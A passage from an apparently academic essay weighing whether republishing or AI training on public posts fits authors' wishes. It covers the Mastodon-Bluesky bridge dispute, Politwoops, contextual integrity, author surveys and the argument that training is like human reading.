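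Defenders of the bridge answered that the fediverse already spreads posts without asking. When somebody on another server follows a Mastodon user, that server fetches and stores the user's posts, even though the user may never have heard of it. We Distribute's opinion piece *Tear Down Walls, and Build Bridges* calls the fediverse "opt-out by design" because servers can connect until somebody blocks them. On this view, Bridgy Fed would do what every server does and also translate the posts. It would respect blocks, pass on edits and deletions, and leave private posts alone, and it would not crawl the network or build a search index. Evan Prodromou, who helped write the standard that fediverse servers use, thought it reasonable to treat the bridge like any other new server, letting connections start and leaving users to control them afterwards. A social.coop member went further and argued that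 running an open interface already implies consent, and that blogs, search engines and the Internet Archive all depend on that assumption.

This is a good answer to the charge that Barrett was breaking the network's rules, but it does little to support step 2. The objectors could have misunderstood federation, or been inconsistent about it, and still not have wanted their posts on Bluesky. The Nexus of Privacy's *Eight tips about consent for fediverse developers* makes roughly this point when it advises developers not to tell people their position is inconsistent. The article holds that posting publicly is consent for everybody to see a post, but not necessarily for other uses. That principle is hard to apply to a bridge, which does little with a post except let more people see it. An anonymous comparison in the same article fits better. Anyone may photograph you in the street, but it is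 still sleazy to follow you around taking candid pictures and post them elsewhere.

A fediverse user called Hrefna thinks consent can be assumed for typical server behaviour until the author withdraws it. Nobody expects a server's operator to write to every author before adding a dislike button, because the server otherwise behaves like any other. Whether assumed consent covers the bridge depends on how one describes it, since it was another server but also connected to a company's network that some of these authors had deliberately stayed out of.

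Barrett began to back down the day after the announcement. It's FOSS's *Developer's Move to Bridge Mastodon and Bluesky Sparks Debate!* reported his new plan for "discoverable opt-in". According to Barrett's *Bridgy Fed status update*, the bridge would message a Mastodon user the first time anyone on Bluesky tried to follow them, and would treat no reply as a refusal. In the version that launched later in 2024, Mastodon users had to turn the bridge on by following its account. *Last Week in Fediverse* counted 1,200 accounts that had joined before any announcement, about 750 of them fediverse accounts now visible on Bluesky.

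It is hard to tell what most Mastodon users wanted. The objectors chose to speak up, so they may not be typical, and the 96% who left search switched off may have been refusing or may not have made a choice. The 750 early joiners were a tiny share of up to 1.2 million monthly users, but hardly anybody had heard that the bridge was open. When social.coop voted in September 2024 on whether to lift its restrictions on the bridge, lifting them got 37% of the points, keeping them got 33%, and "other" got the rest. Only about two dozen people voted, and the organiser closed the poll early because members disliked its format. If authors do divide about evenly, copying everyone by default is hard to justify, because copying someone who objects usually does more harm than copying someone who agrees does good.

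Individual cases are more informative. The blogger Ben Werdmuller, in *Bluesky and Mastodon users can now talk to each other*, joined the bridge and would have preferred that it not be opt-in, because "the more the merrier". Kissane also uses the bridge, in both directions, partly because her readers could still find her if a server deleted her account. Yet she had thought the opt-out plan too invasive. She would have agreed to the use but objected to being included by default.

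Reece (2026) reported in January that Eugen Rochko, who created Mastodon, had announced he would take his account off the bridge. Rochko estimated that he had about 3,900 followers on Bluesky, and he told them to get a fediverse account if they wanted to keep reading him. He evidently wanted readers, but he wanted them to come to the fediverse. Step 1 may well be true of him and the other objectors, who all posted in public. Step 2 fails for them because they were not seeking an audience on Bluesky.

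The dispute had successors, and Fediverse Report discusses it alongside Bluesky's later proposal to let users state which uses of their posts they allow.

### Posts their authors deleted

Deleting a post is usually the clearest sign an author gives that she no longer wants it read. The site Politwoops published tweets that politicians had deleted. According to ProPublica's *Politwoops*, the Open State Foundation started the project in the Netherlands in 2010, and the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, launched an American version in 2012.

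Ohlemacher (2015), in *Twitter shuts down Politiwoops website*, gives examples of deleted tweets. A Florida congressman's account questioned whether Barack Obama was born in the United States and deleted the tweet after 55 minutes. The Delaware governor's account posted a photo of a woman in leather straps and what looked like a dog collar, and deleted it after 17 minutes. Staff took the blame both times.

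Twitter complained within days of the American launch of Politwoops, which republished politicians' deleted tweets. The Sunlight Foundation recalled on Common Dreams (2015) that the two sides agreed to have people screen out trivial deletions, such as corrected typos and links. In 2015 Twitter cut off the American site, and later that year it blocked more than 30 versions for other countries. The Daily Dot quotes Twitter's explanation that tweeting would be "terrifying" if nobody could take anything back, and that no user deserved that ability more than another. *Rights groups call on Twitter to reverse its ban on Politwoops accounts* (Ingram, 2015) reports the reply from a coalition that included Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The groups agreed that deleting a tweet is a form of expression, but argued that the public's compelling interest in what its officials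 say outweighs an official's "right to a retroactive edit". ProPublica revived the American site in 2016, but a change to Twitter's data service later stopped it from tracking deletions. *After a decade of tracking politicians' deleted tweets, Politwoops is no more* (Willis, 2023) reported its end.

Neither side of the Politwoops dispute thought the politicians wanted their deleted tweets republished. I think most people should approve of Politwoops, but they have to defend it by the public's interest in scrutinising its officials, and that defence doesn't cover a hobbyist. If she deletes her pump post, someone running a mirror that keeps it can't appeal to that interest, and can no longer be confident that she wants the post read.

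Deletions need some interpretation, because people also remove posts over typos, or lose a hundred harmless ones when they close an account in anger. Sunlight's reviewers could look at each tweet and reasonably guess why it was deleted, which isn't possible for an archive of millions of pages. An archive can take pages down on request, though, and a bridge can pass deletions on automatically, as Barrett's was designed to do. Either practice makes it easier to claim that the copy fits what the author wants.

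### Audiences the author did not have in mind

Most people who post have an audience in mind, usually one smaller than the whole public. Suppose a student with forty followers makes a clumsy joke, and an account with two million followers reposts it with a sneering caption. Her joke now reaches far more people, but she would almost certainly undo the repost if she could. The repost shows her exact words and her name, with a link, which are the features that made quotation look safe. Here they make things worse, because the crowd can follow the link straight to her.

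In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users about academics who study tweets. Few had known that researchers might use their public tweets, and a majority thought researchers should not be able to do so without consent. Their answers varied considerably with who was doing the research, what it was about, and how the researchers would carry it out and publish it. The survey was exploratory and came out four years before ChatGPT, and Twitter has since changed its owner and name. It also asked about research, which may quote a tweet or only count it, so it doesn't show how many people would object to a mirror of their posts. Still, it is evidence that many people who post publicly don't welcome every use of their posts.

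How researchers handle posts offers a more recent, indirect comparison. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,628 Reddit posts, nearly all from forums for teenagers, about young people's use of AI companions, meaning chatbots that people treat as friends, confidants or partners. The researchers didn't ask the posters, because asking so many people was impractical and would have meant contacting minors about sensitive matters. But they printed no usernames and paraphrased every excerpt so that nobody could find its author with a search engine. They also did not release the text, because a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual adolescents.

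The researchers had one of OpenAI's models read and label all 1,628 posts, at a cost of $9.46, under terms that by default keep such inputs out of training. So they accepted machine analysis and treated republishing as the danger, which is nearly the reverse of allowing republishing but forbidding training. The comparison is limited, because labelling a post is not training on it and these posts were unusually sensitive. Even so, a teenager who wrote about having nobody to talk to would probably rather have a program count her post than see it quoted under her username.

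### Contextual integrity

In each of these cases, copying changed who received the information, or on what terms. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, centers on such changes. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, if a patient tells her doctor that she drinks too much, the doctor may share this with a specialist in confidence but not with the patient's employer.

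To apply the theory, one compares the original flow of information with the new one on five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions of transfer, such as "in confidence" or "for a fee". *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to language models and explains that a change in any one feature can change the expectation of privacy. If the norms of the original setting don't allow the change, that counts against the new flow, but not decisively, because Nissenbaum accepts that a new practice can sometimes serve a setting's purposes better than the old one did.

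Here are the five features for the pump post.

| Feature | On the forum | On the mirror | In a training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The hobbyist | The mirror's operator | A crawler or an archive |
| Recipient | Members and passing readers | Other readers | A training program and, indirectly, a chatbot's users |
| Subject | The hobbyist | The same | The same, perhaps without her username |
| Type of information | Repair advice | The same | The same, among billions of documents |
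| Conditions of transfer | Open to all, and she can edit or delete it | Open to all, but changes only if the operator updates it | Bulk copying, often for profit, and hard to undo after training |

The mirror changes who sends the post and gives her less control over it. But its readers are still people with leaking pumps, reading for the reason she wrote, and the norms of a repair forum very likely allow that. The training set changes the recipient much more, because no one who could thank or correct her reads the post there, and a forum in 2012 had no norms about training chatbots. For this post, contextual integrity gives some support to allowing the mirror but forbidding training. The support is modest, because contextual integrity is a theory of privacy and the post reveals little more than that she owned a leaking pump.

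For a more personal post, republishing can be worse for the author than training. A woman might write on a small divorce forum under a username that her former husband would recognise. If a mirror of her post appears in search results, it may reach him, the reader she most wanted to avoid. If a model is trained on the post instead, it will probably change the model slightly and never reach him.

Training carries this risk too. Brown and colleagues warn that models tend to memorise unusual passages, which are more likely to be private, and report that researchers recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. But anyone can read her words on the mirror without special effort, so contextual integrity counts more heavily against republishing them than against training on them.

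Contextual integrity also depends on a setting's members broadly agreeing on its norms, and in 2024 the fediverse's members did not. Kissane doubts that the two sides' views of the network can ever be reconciled, since one side defines it by what the technical standard permits and the other by habits of asking first. The theory helps explain why people were so angry about the bridge, but it can't settle whose norms should have prevailed.

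Brown and colleagues also distinguish text that anyone can reach from text that its author meant for the public. People sometimes post a stranger's home address to harass them, which makes the address publicly accessible against the stranger's wishes. A programmer may list a phone number publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only so that people can ask about the software. The paper concludes that developers should train language models only on text explicitly intended for fully public use.

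This distinction is useful for telling posts apart, but it doesn't separate republishing from training. Nobody should train on the home address, and nobody should mirror it either. The hobbyist wrote for any stranger whose pump leaked, so her post is about as public as forum posts get. On a relaxed reading of the rule, both the mirror and the company may use it. A strict reading, which requires authors to have explicitly intended every future use, would exclude almost every forum post from training and, if applied evenly, from most archives.

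Even if an author wants to be heard, other people mentioned in the post may not want it republished. Suppose the hobbyist had written that her neighbour botched the first repair. He did not publish the post, and he may want as few people as possible to read it.

### How much of step 2 survives

Authors who want to be heard have reason to welcome a copy that brings a post to more of the people they wrote it for and leaves them some say over it afterwards. Most quotation with a link, ordinary reposting, and the rescue of a closing repair forum fit this description. The case for mirroring a forum that is still open is weaker, because the copy adds few readers and may keep posts their authors have deleted. Authors who turn on a bridge also have reason to welcome the copies it makes. For those who haven't, the evidence from Mastodon is too divided to support a confident guess about whether they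 would want their posts bridged.

The appeal to authors' wishes doesn't support showing people deleted posts, reposting someone so that a crowd will jeer at her, or putting a support group's conversations where search engines will find them. Some of those copies may still be justified by their value to other people, as Politwoops was. A general archive of the web holds posts of all these kinds and can't sort them by what each author would want, so its defenders will need the same justification. They then can't object in principle when an AI company also appeals to the good its product does for others, though they can dispute how much good that is.

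## Do authors want their posts used for training?

Step 3 of the likely-wishes argument is that training does nothing for an author who wants to be heard. The argument condemns training only if most authors would also refuse it if asked. There is more survey evidence about training than about mirrors or bridges, and most of the answers are hostile to training.

### What people tell researchers

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked people whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. After filtering, the 2025 survey had responses from 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (people who research or build AI). Among the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% among practitioners. More than half of the public respondents used chatbots, so the opposition didn't come only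 from people who don't use them.

The sample was self-selected and mostly European. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires. People who are angry about AI are probably more likely to open a survey about it, but the bias would have to be very large to hide a majority in favour of training without asking. Even if opponents had been three times as likely as supporters to take part, they would still outnumber supporters by more than seven to one in the wider public.

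The wording of the question is a bigger problem. "Copyright holders" probably made people think of novelists and musicians, though a forum post about a pump is usually under copyright too. The question was also about training without explicit consent, and someone can insist on being asked while intending to say yes. Kissane felt that way about the bridge to Bluesky. So the survey shows that most respondents want companies to ask first, but it doesn't measure how many would then refuse.

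How much this matters depends on what we mean by an author's likely wishes. If we mean what she would say when asked, the survey is only indirect evidence. If we include whether she would mind a company going ahead without asking, as the example of the absent colleague's book suggested we should, the survey is close to direct evidence. But the defender must then apply the same test to republishing. Authors who would happily agree to a mirror may still mind if its operator never asks, and Loakman and Lin did not ask about republishing, so we can't compare the two.

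Professional writers are at least as opposed. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, surveyed 2,400 of its members at the end of 2023, and 96% objected to AI companies training on their work without their express consent (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *FICSIM*). The timing may have raised the figure, because The Atlantic had revealed a few months earlier that developers were training models on Books3, a collection of pirated books (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025, *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*). Many members were presumably thinking of developers who hadn't even bought a copy of the books they used.

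Smaller studies report similar views. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) found that almost all the creative workers interviewed wanted companies to ask before training on their work. It also found that the workers' decisions may change as the technology does, which is a reason not to rely on consent given years ago. In *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, all participants agreed that nobody should train on copyrighted creative work unless the creator consents and is compensated. The Authors Alliance, which speaks for authors who write for the public benefit, is an exception. According to Gero and colleagues, it told the US Copyright Office that most training is lawful without permission and that licensing schemes would be impractical.

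Some novelists now refuse AI training in print. For *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl read the copyright pages of recent books, mostly fiction, from Amazon Canada's lists around New Year 2025. They found a statement forbidding AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers and 13 of 77 "hot new releases", or about one book in six. Self-published books, where the author usually writes the statement, had nearly the same rate as traditionally published ones, where the publisher usually supplies it.

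A statement against AI training is free to add, but five books in six didn't have one. Some of their authors may not have minded training, but others probably didn't know about the statements or didn't think they would work. Those doubts would have been reasonable, since Brown, Lamb and Byl think the statements probably have no legal force.

Many of these authors don't want their books republished either. The statement in Dav Pilkey's children's book *Dog Man: Big Jim Begins* forbids anyone to reproduce, transmit or download any part of it, or to train AI on it, without the publisher's written permission. A free mirror of a novel competes with the copies the novelist sells. So although the evidence of opposition to training is most lopsided among professional authors, it gives little support to treating republishing and training differently. The hobbyist gave her post away, and she could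 easily disagree with professional authors about both uses.

### Comparing the two uses

The likely-wishes argument needs authors who would accept republishing and refuse training. Surveys that put both questions to the same people are hard to find, but a little arithmetic shows what one would have to report. Suppose 90% of a forum's members object to unasked training, and a share *r* object to unasked republishing. Then

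90% − r ≤ share who object only to training ≤ 100% − r

At most 90% of members object only to training if *r*, the share who object to republishing, is below 10%. If *r* is 20%, between 70% and 80% object only to training, so the asymmetric stance fits most members' wishes. If *r* is 60%, between 30% and 40% object only to training, so the stance doesn't fit most members' wishes. Members who object only to training are certain to be a majority if *r* is below 40%, and can't be one if it is 50% or more.

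Nobody knows *r* for an ordinary forum, and the 90% comes from a sample that may not resemble such a forum's users. *r* is presumably tiny for quotation with a link, but it could be large for a commercial mirror. In the older survey of Twitter users, a majority thought even academic researchers should need consent to use their tweets.

Gero and colleagues, who interviewed 33 novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers in North America, come closest to a comparison. Many of the writers described themselves as part of a "creative chain", in which people learn from, imitate and rework each other's writing. They didn't think every use of their work required consent, but training "felt different" to them. One romance novelist compared it to selling foreign rights, which a writer would negotiate in a contract. Whenever the interviewees talked about an audience or a reader, they meant a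 human one.

One essayist and novelist held a view very close to the asymmetric stance. They had published work throughout their gender transitions and were comfortable with people finding the old pieces online, where readers could see when each was written. They feared that a language model would remove this context and that the result could be used against their community.

Another participant, a professional novelist and journalist, leaned the other way. This writer asks the publisher to send a legal demand whenever a free copy of one of the books turns up, but found it "incredible" to have influenced how a machine thinks, and thought this was a more likely way to be remembered than an encyclopedia entry. The writer also thought that anyone who wants a professional's expertise should expect to pay for it. On the likely-wishes argument, mirroring this person's books would be worse than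 training on them.

These interviews are limited as a defense of the stance because they don't show how the writers would feel about a mirror of their work. The writers mostly welcomed other people learning from their work or building on it, and neither is republishing. When they discussed full copies of their books, they were talking about piracy.

Johnson and colleagues got consent from fan fiction authors to build a collection of 90 long stories for testing how well AI models judge literary similarity. They asked authors individually by commenting on their stories at Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site. The researchers promised to publish the texts, to train no models on them, and to make everyone who downloaded them accept the same restriction. The licence lets people copy, modify and even sell the collection, but not train models on it.

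These authors agreed to republishing on terms that forbid training, which is the closest any real group comes to the asymmetric stance. But the researchers proposed the ban, after consulting members of fan communities, and never asked the authors whether they would have agreed without it. Authors who ignored or disliked the request are not in the collection. The site temporarily suspended the researchers' account for spam because they had left the same message for every author, and the researchers decided not to ask anyone else.

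### Anger on Bluesky and at Meta

On 26 November 2024 a developer affiliated with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a collection of one million Bluesky posts. Any program can read Bluesky's public posts through an open feed. Its description prohibited uses such as building bots or extracting people's personal information. Many Bluesky users responded with insults, accusations of theft and, in some cases, death threats. Within 12 hours the developer had removed the collection and apologised for the lack of transparency and consent. Other people quickly posted larger collections, including one of 20 million posts.

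Eugene Yan, in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, looked at the critical replies and the accounts behind them. At first the main complaint seemed to be that nobody had asked permission. Yan then found two clusters among the critics. One was people who objected explicitly to AI training, many of them artists, writers and musicians. The other was people who posted adult content, and Yan guessed that they disliked having sensitive posts stored where they couldn't delete them. Together they made up only 10% to 20% of the critics. Most of the others had ordinary profiles and posted about everyday life.

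Yan sampled accounts informally, works in the field the critics were attacking, and had quarreled with some of them, so his percentages are rough. They still give some reason to doubt that only professional artists mind. They leave out users who saw the news and didn't care, who may have been far more numerous.

The million posts would have made almost no difference to a large model. A Bluesky post can be at most 300 characters long, or about 75 tokens, so the collection held at most about 75 million. That is less than one part in 5,000 of the text in the small OPEN-1B run described earlier. The critics were evidently not responding to the size of the contribution. One asked whether anyone had trained a model on the posts yet, and another wrote, "keep my data out of your damn LLM training set".

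The case is also hard to use against training alone, because the developer had published a copy of other people's posts on a site where anyone could read or download them, which is republishing as defined here. If Yan guessed right, the adult-content cluster objected to that copy. One art student's profile, which Yan reproduces, says "No AI" and "do not edit or repost". Most critics probably saw the copy as a step towards training and had no separate opinion about mirrors, but we can't use their anger to separate objections to training from objections to republishing.

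In 2026 Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool for designing custom feeds. It soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network, which news coverage attributed to an anti-AI user base. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found more varied views in interviews with 20 Bluesky and Mastodon users about seven possible uses of generative AI, from correcting spelling to summarising feeds. The users' judgements depended on the technology, how it was introduced, and what it was for. None of the seven uses was training, so the study doesn't show how many people would refuse that. It does suggest that a single question about training "by companies" misses distinctions that matter to them. Gero and colleagues added questions about the type of institution during their study, because some writers cared a great deal whether a corporation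 or a non-profit was collecting the data.

Meta provoked a broader reaction in October 2026 when it rewrote its commercial terms for business accounts. The new terms would have let it use content from the accounts' websites to "develop, improve, research, train" its products, among other things. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) describes many artists and small-business owners as livid, particularly because the terms covered websites merely connected to a Meta account. Users in Britain and the European Union, but not the United States, could file an objection, and some posted instructions for finding the form.

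Meta postponed its new AI training terms from 30 October to 20 November. It then deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products, though the terms still gave it broad freedom to scrape. In early November it paused the update. Cole (2026) reported this on 5 November in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*. By then a Norwegian court had suspended the terms, in a case that 180 media companies supported, and Britain's competition authority had said it would investigate.

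This is good evidence that many people who publish for a living refuse training on Meta's terms, but weaker evidence about hobbyists. News publishers have advertising and subscriptions to protect, and some of the anger was about Meta taking material from outside its own platforms, which people might have resented whatever Meta did with it. The pause doesn't measure users' feelings either, because a court and a regulator were involved. The number of people who used the European objection form would be more informative, though it would leave out everyone who never found the form.

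### Authors who want to be in the training data

A minority of authors would like companies to train on their writing. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about language models for years, says in *You Should Write More Online* that he would pay to make sure his website was in the training data. He argues that people who stop posting for fear of scrapers are erasing their facts, values and preferences from the future, because AI models will increasingly carry such information. He also uploads heavily documented code so that future models will suit his needs better. He admits that there are drawbacks, since models may be able to identify the author of an anonymous comment from its style.

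In *Pro AI Bots Scraping List Archives*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) wants AI trained on his posts so that they can help more people. Kaufman calls contra dances, a kind of folk dance in which a caller announces the moves, and he belongs to a mailing list for callers. The list was considering closing its archives to non-subscribers to keep AI bots out. He had once replied to a question there to warn that a particular sequence of moves no longer works well because the dance has changed. He wanted the warning to reach the person who asked, other members, people who found the archive by searching, and anyone they told about it. More and more people now ask a chatbot instead of a search engine, and he wants them to get good answers too. He writes that keeping the archives out of training would do "the opposite of what I want".

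Kaufman has reservations about AI. He compares current models to a person who has read a lot, can't remember where they read it, and sometimes invents a plausible answer. He also thinks AI carries a significant risk of killing everyone, but he prefers to judge each use by its effects rather than oppose every use.

Closing the archive to stop bots would also have kept out people who find it by searching. An author who dislikes training but wants readers may have to choose between an open archive that companies can train on and a closed one that few people can read. Scott (2025), a vintage-computer hobbyist, faced the same choice over his own website and told a mailing list that measures against bots would probably inconvenience legitimate visitors too. Survey respondents who are asked only whether companies should train without consent don't have to consider this trade-off, and some of the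 90% might accept training if the alternative was losing their readers.

Members of the same mailing list did not always have the worries about copying that one might expect. Scott welcomed archives such as the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, because people die, providers shut down and knowledge disappears. The member who started this part of the discussion, who runs a vintage-computing site, had said it would be a bummer to find copies of his site elsewhere.

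Some writers want to influence AI more than they want to inform the public. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, has doubts about that ambition, which he splits into three aims in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Writing For The AIs*. The first is to help models learn what the writer knows. When GPT refers him to one of his own posts, he thinks it would be good if it did the same for the next thousand people with his question. But he expects this benefit to last only a few years, until models can review the evidence as well as he can.

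The second aim is to change what models believe. Alexander imagines writing a good argument for atheism. The AI company will probably train its model to be neutral about religion, whatever the model picked up from the web. If it didn't, and the model averaged everything written on the subject, his essay would have almost no effect. If the model could think the question through, it would soon go far beyond his essay. An essay would matter only if AI ended up somewhere between those two cases, and he knows of no obvious reason why it should.

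The third aim is to leave enough text for a future AI to imitate or even recreate the writer. Alexander has no practical objection, but the idea gives him the creeps. He hates reading AI imitations of his style and doubts that a copy of him would be him. He is also uneasy about steering future people towards his own tastes, since a liberal society should let them choose their own.

These writers belong to a small and unusual group who follow AI closely enough to write essays about being in its training data. Loakman and Lin found that only 4% of the public supported training without asking, so a company that trained on everything would use the work of many more people who mind than people like Gwern. If 40 of the 1,000 authors in the earlier example were in favour, instead of 700, training would do more good than harm only if each right guess did more than 24 times as much good as a wrong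 guess did harm.

### Being heard through a chatbot

Suppose the stranger with the leaking pump asks a chatbot and learns to check the shaft seal, partly because a company trained it on the hobbyist's post. Whether this gives the hobbyist what she wanted depends on why she posted. If she wanted people to stop throwing away good pumps, the chatbot has helped. People have always passed on advice without saying where they got it, and Kaufman says he also hopes to reach people who hear his warning second-hand. If she wanted readers to know that she is good with pumps, the chatbot has done nothing for her, because the stranger doesn't know she exists.

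| What the author may want | Mirror of the post | Training on the post |
|---|---|---|
| The advice reaches people who need it | Yes, if they find the page | Sometimes, blended with other sources |
| People know who gave it | Usually, under her username | No, unless the chatbot also searches and cites her |
| People read her own sentences | Yes | Rarely, when a model reproduces its training text |
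| She influences later AI models | Only if a crawler copies the mirror | Yes, usually very slightly |

Authors often want several things at once. Scott says that his goal is to help people, so a model that trains on his site and then helps someone meets that goal indirectly. But he also thinks everyone deserves recognition for their work, and he would support a law requiring AI answers to cite their sources. He worries about what he calls "content laundering", in which a model trains on his page, somebody publishes an article written by the model, and the next model trains on that article. His information might survive, but nobody could trace it to him or easily check whether it was still right.

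Other authors care less about recognition. The fan fiction writers who agreed to join the collection by Johnson and colleagues accepted a number in place of their pseudonyms. In the interviews by Gero and colleagues, several writers wanted credit, but one of them, a novelist, doubted that it would achieve much, because no chatbot user would read a list of 864,000 contributors. Step 3 concerns whether authors posted in order to get credit. Whether a trainer owes them credit even if they don't ask for it is a separate moral question.

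The kind of post matters too. A chatbot can reword a repair tip and still deliver nearly all of what made it worth posting. Someone who writes a poem, or an account of a miscarriage, usually wants people to read that particular piece and know that a person wrote it. One poet told Gero and colleagues that writing was a reason to connect with other people. Training on that poet's work may help a model write better poems, but it doesn't connect the poet with anyone.

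Even for practical advice, the hobbyist has only a weak claim to have been heard if the chatbot would have given the same answer without her post. Plenty of other sources mention seals, and her post is a tiny share of the training text. Kaufman has a better claim because few people have written about which contra-dance moves no longer fit together, so his warning could be one of a model's few sources on the subject. Training is therefore more likely to carry an author's idea to new people when the knowledge is obscure. It may also be more likely to garble the idea, since the model has fewer other sources to correct it. If a chatbot recommended the very sequence Kaufman had warned against, that would be worse for him than not being heard at all.

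So step 3 is false for some authors who post to share information, and true for many who want recognition or a reader. Yet in surveys nine people in ten oppose training without permission, and most of that opposition probably has little to do with being heard. The Bluesky critics talked about consent and theft, the professional writers about pay and respect, and many of the people angry at Meta about a company taking content from their websites without asking. A hobbyist could agree that a chatbot had spread her advice further than any mirror site and still refuse to let its maker train on her posts.

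## Is training like a person reading?

Nobody needs the hobbyist's permission to learn from her post about pumps. A professional plumber can read it and charge for repairs using her method for the next twenty years without wronging her, even if she dislikes plumbers. If training a model is the same sort of act, a company that trains on her post doesn't wrong her either, no matter how many authors tell researchers they would refuse permission.

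Kaufman, the dance caller who wants AI trained on his posts, made this argument a week after the release of ChatGPT, in *Machine Learning Consent* (2022). Developers had trained models on his blog and on code he had uploaded to GitHub, and none of them had asked him. He answered that people learn from one another's work without consent all the time. Models do "a pretty similar thing" when they learn from examples, so what people may do with their brains should be "equally ok for us to do with our tools". Laid out in full, the argument makes three claims and draws a conclusion:

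- Anyone may read a public post, learn from it and use what they learned, without asking its author.
- Training a model on a post is a way of learning from it.
- The differences between the two, such as how much a model takes in and how fast, have no moral importance.
- So anyone may train a model on a public post without asking its author.

Supporters often leave the claim about quantity and speed unstated. Boyd (2024) states it explicitly in *When Is Fair Use "Fair" for AI (and When Is It "Use")?* to criticise the argument.

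The comparison with reading casts doubt on step 4 of the likely-wishes argument, the claim that using a post without asking is wrong if its author would probably refuse. Suppose the hobbyist ends her post with "Professional plumbers may not learn from this." Her refusal is sincere and plumbers know about it, but it doesn't bind them. The mayor with the fallen bridge couldn't veto a quotation either, but the public had an interest in that quotation, whereas the plumber serves only his own interest. Authors therefore have no right to refuse some uses of their posts, and a defender of the asymmetric stance has to explain why training isn't one of them.

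Kaufman defends only the ordinary case, where a model's output draws on a wide range of earlier work. A person who draws too heavily on one source has to follow rules about permission and acknowledgement, and a commenter on the post added that someone who copies too closely gets accused of plagiarism. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had already reproduced a well-known piece of code word for word, but Kaufman thinks developers can fix this by checking outputs.

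The comparison also works best for material that people may read for free. *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Brauneis, 2024) points out that human authors pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from. *Unfair Learning* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that if the usual arguments for free training are good, they apply to people too, and hardly anyone would need to pay for a copyrighted work again. Both points count against developers who trained on pirated novels, but they do little for the hobbyist, who charges nobody.

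The same comparison comes up in the dispute over AI art. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. Shoemaker (2024) stresses that artists commonly, perhaps unavoidably, learn from other artists and imitate their styles, so a right broad enough to stop image generators might stop artists too. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, reports this point and says the central challenge is to find a right that lets creators restrict training without restricting human learning.

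Boyd replies that the comparison gets much of its appeal from describing programs with words meant for people. The AI music company Udio writes that its model has "listened" to recordings, just as students do. But listening and studying are things that beings with moral status do, and a company can't claim a person's liberties for a program by describing it as if it were a person. This answers the weakest version of the argument but not Kaufman's, because he claims the liberty for the people who use the tool. An astronomer may look at the stars through a telescope, whether or not the telescope has a right to look. To answer Kaufman, one has to find something about this particular tool that matters.

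### Speed, scale and purpose

The obvious difference between training and reading is scale. According to Brauneis, OpenAI apparently trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion words, in three months. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 76,000 years to read that much. At that pace, even the text for the small OPEN-1B run would take about 2,300 years. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* recounts how two American judges took opposite views of whether this difference matters.

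Sloan rules out the comparison before starting his argument because, he says, speed and scale always influence our judgements about what is safe and permissible. No human could answer requests from a million people at once, forever. In an earlier essay, *at home in high dimensional space*, he admitted that he had learned from a great many copyrighted books. But that took him decades, and he writes about one book every four years. He thinks that when a capability grows this much, the result is "a different activity altogether".

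The quantity and speed of an activity sometimes affect whether it is acceptable. It is normal for a neighbour to notice when you leave for work. If a company logs when everyone in the city leaves home and keeps the records for ten years, each record is as innocent as the neighbour's glance, but burglars, employers and jealous husbands could all misuse the collection.

In *Training C-3PO*, Manton Reece, who works on the blogging service Micro.blog, imagines the Star Wars robot reading books around the clock for years and people then asking him about them. Reece thinks that would be fine. Training differs because it is much faster and because every copy of the model gets the knowledge at once. But that leaves open how fast is too fast, and whether a personal assistant may learn from the web for one user if it shares nothing with other models.

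Scale can matter even without a sharp line. Nobody can say exactly how loud a party must be to count as a nuisance, but some parties plainly are one. The bigger problem for the asymmetric stance is that some training is very small. A student who trains a little model at home on a thousand posts like the hobbyist's uses about 400,000 words, which a person could read in 27 hours. The stance forbids the student's training as well as OpenAI's, but scale is no reason to forbid the student's.

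Republishing has also changed in scale. Copying a stranger's paragraph by hand takes a few minutes, while software can copy an entire forum overnight, and web archives hold more pages than people could copy by hand. If doing something billions of times makes it a different activity, then archiving the web is a different activity from quoting a post. Anyone who condemns training because of its scale therefore has to explain why the scale of web archives is harmless.

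The explanation would presumably be about what each collection is for, and Sloan does go on to judge models by their purpose. He thinks close to 90% of a language model's value comes from the world's writing, though he would accept an estimate of half. He says training on that writing is not okay if models mainly produce writing and other media that crowd out human work, because the technology would be undermining the shared writing it grew out of. He thinks it's probably okay if models deliver some profound public good, or even might.

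On this basis he judged image generators "probably not okay" and language models such as Claude "probably okay". He considered the question nearly settled for code, partly because programmers who share open-source code have long expected others to reuse it in surprising ways. In February 2025 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that AI would bring great scientific advances.

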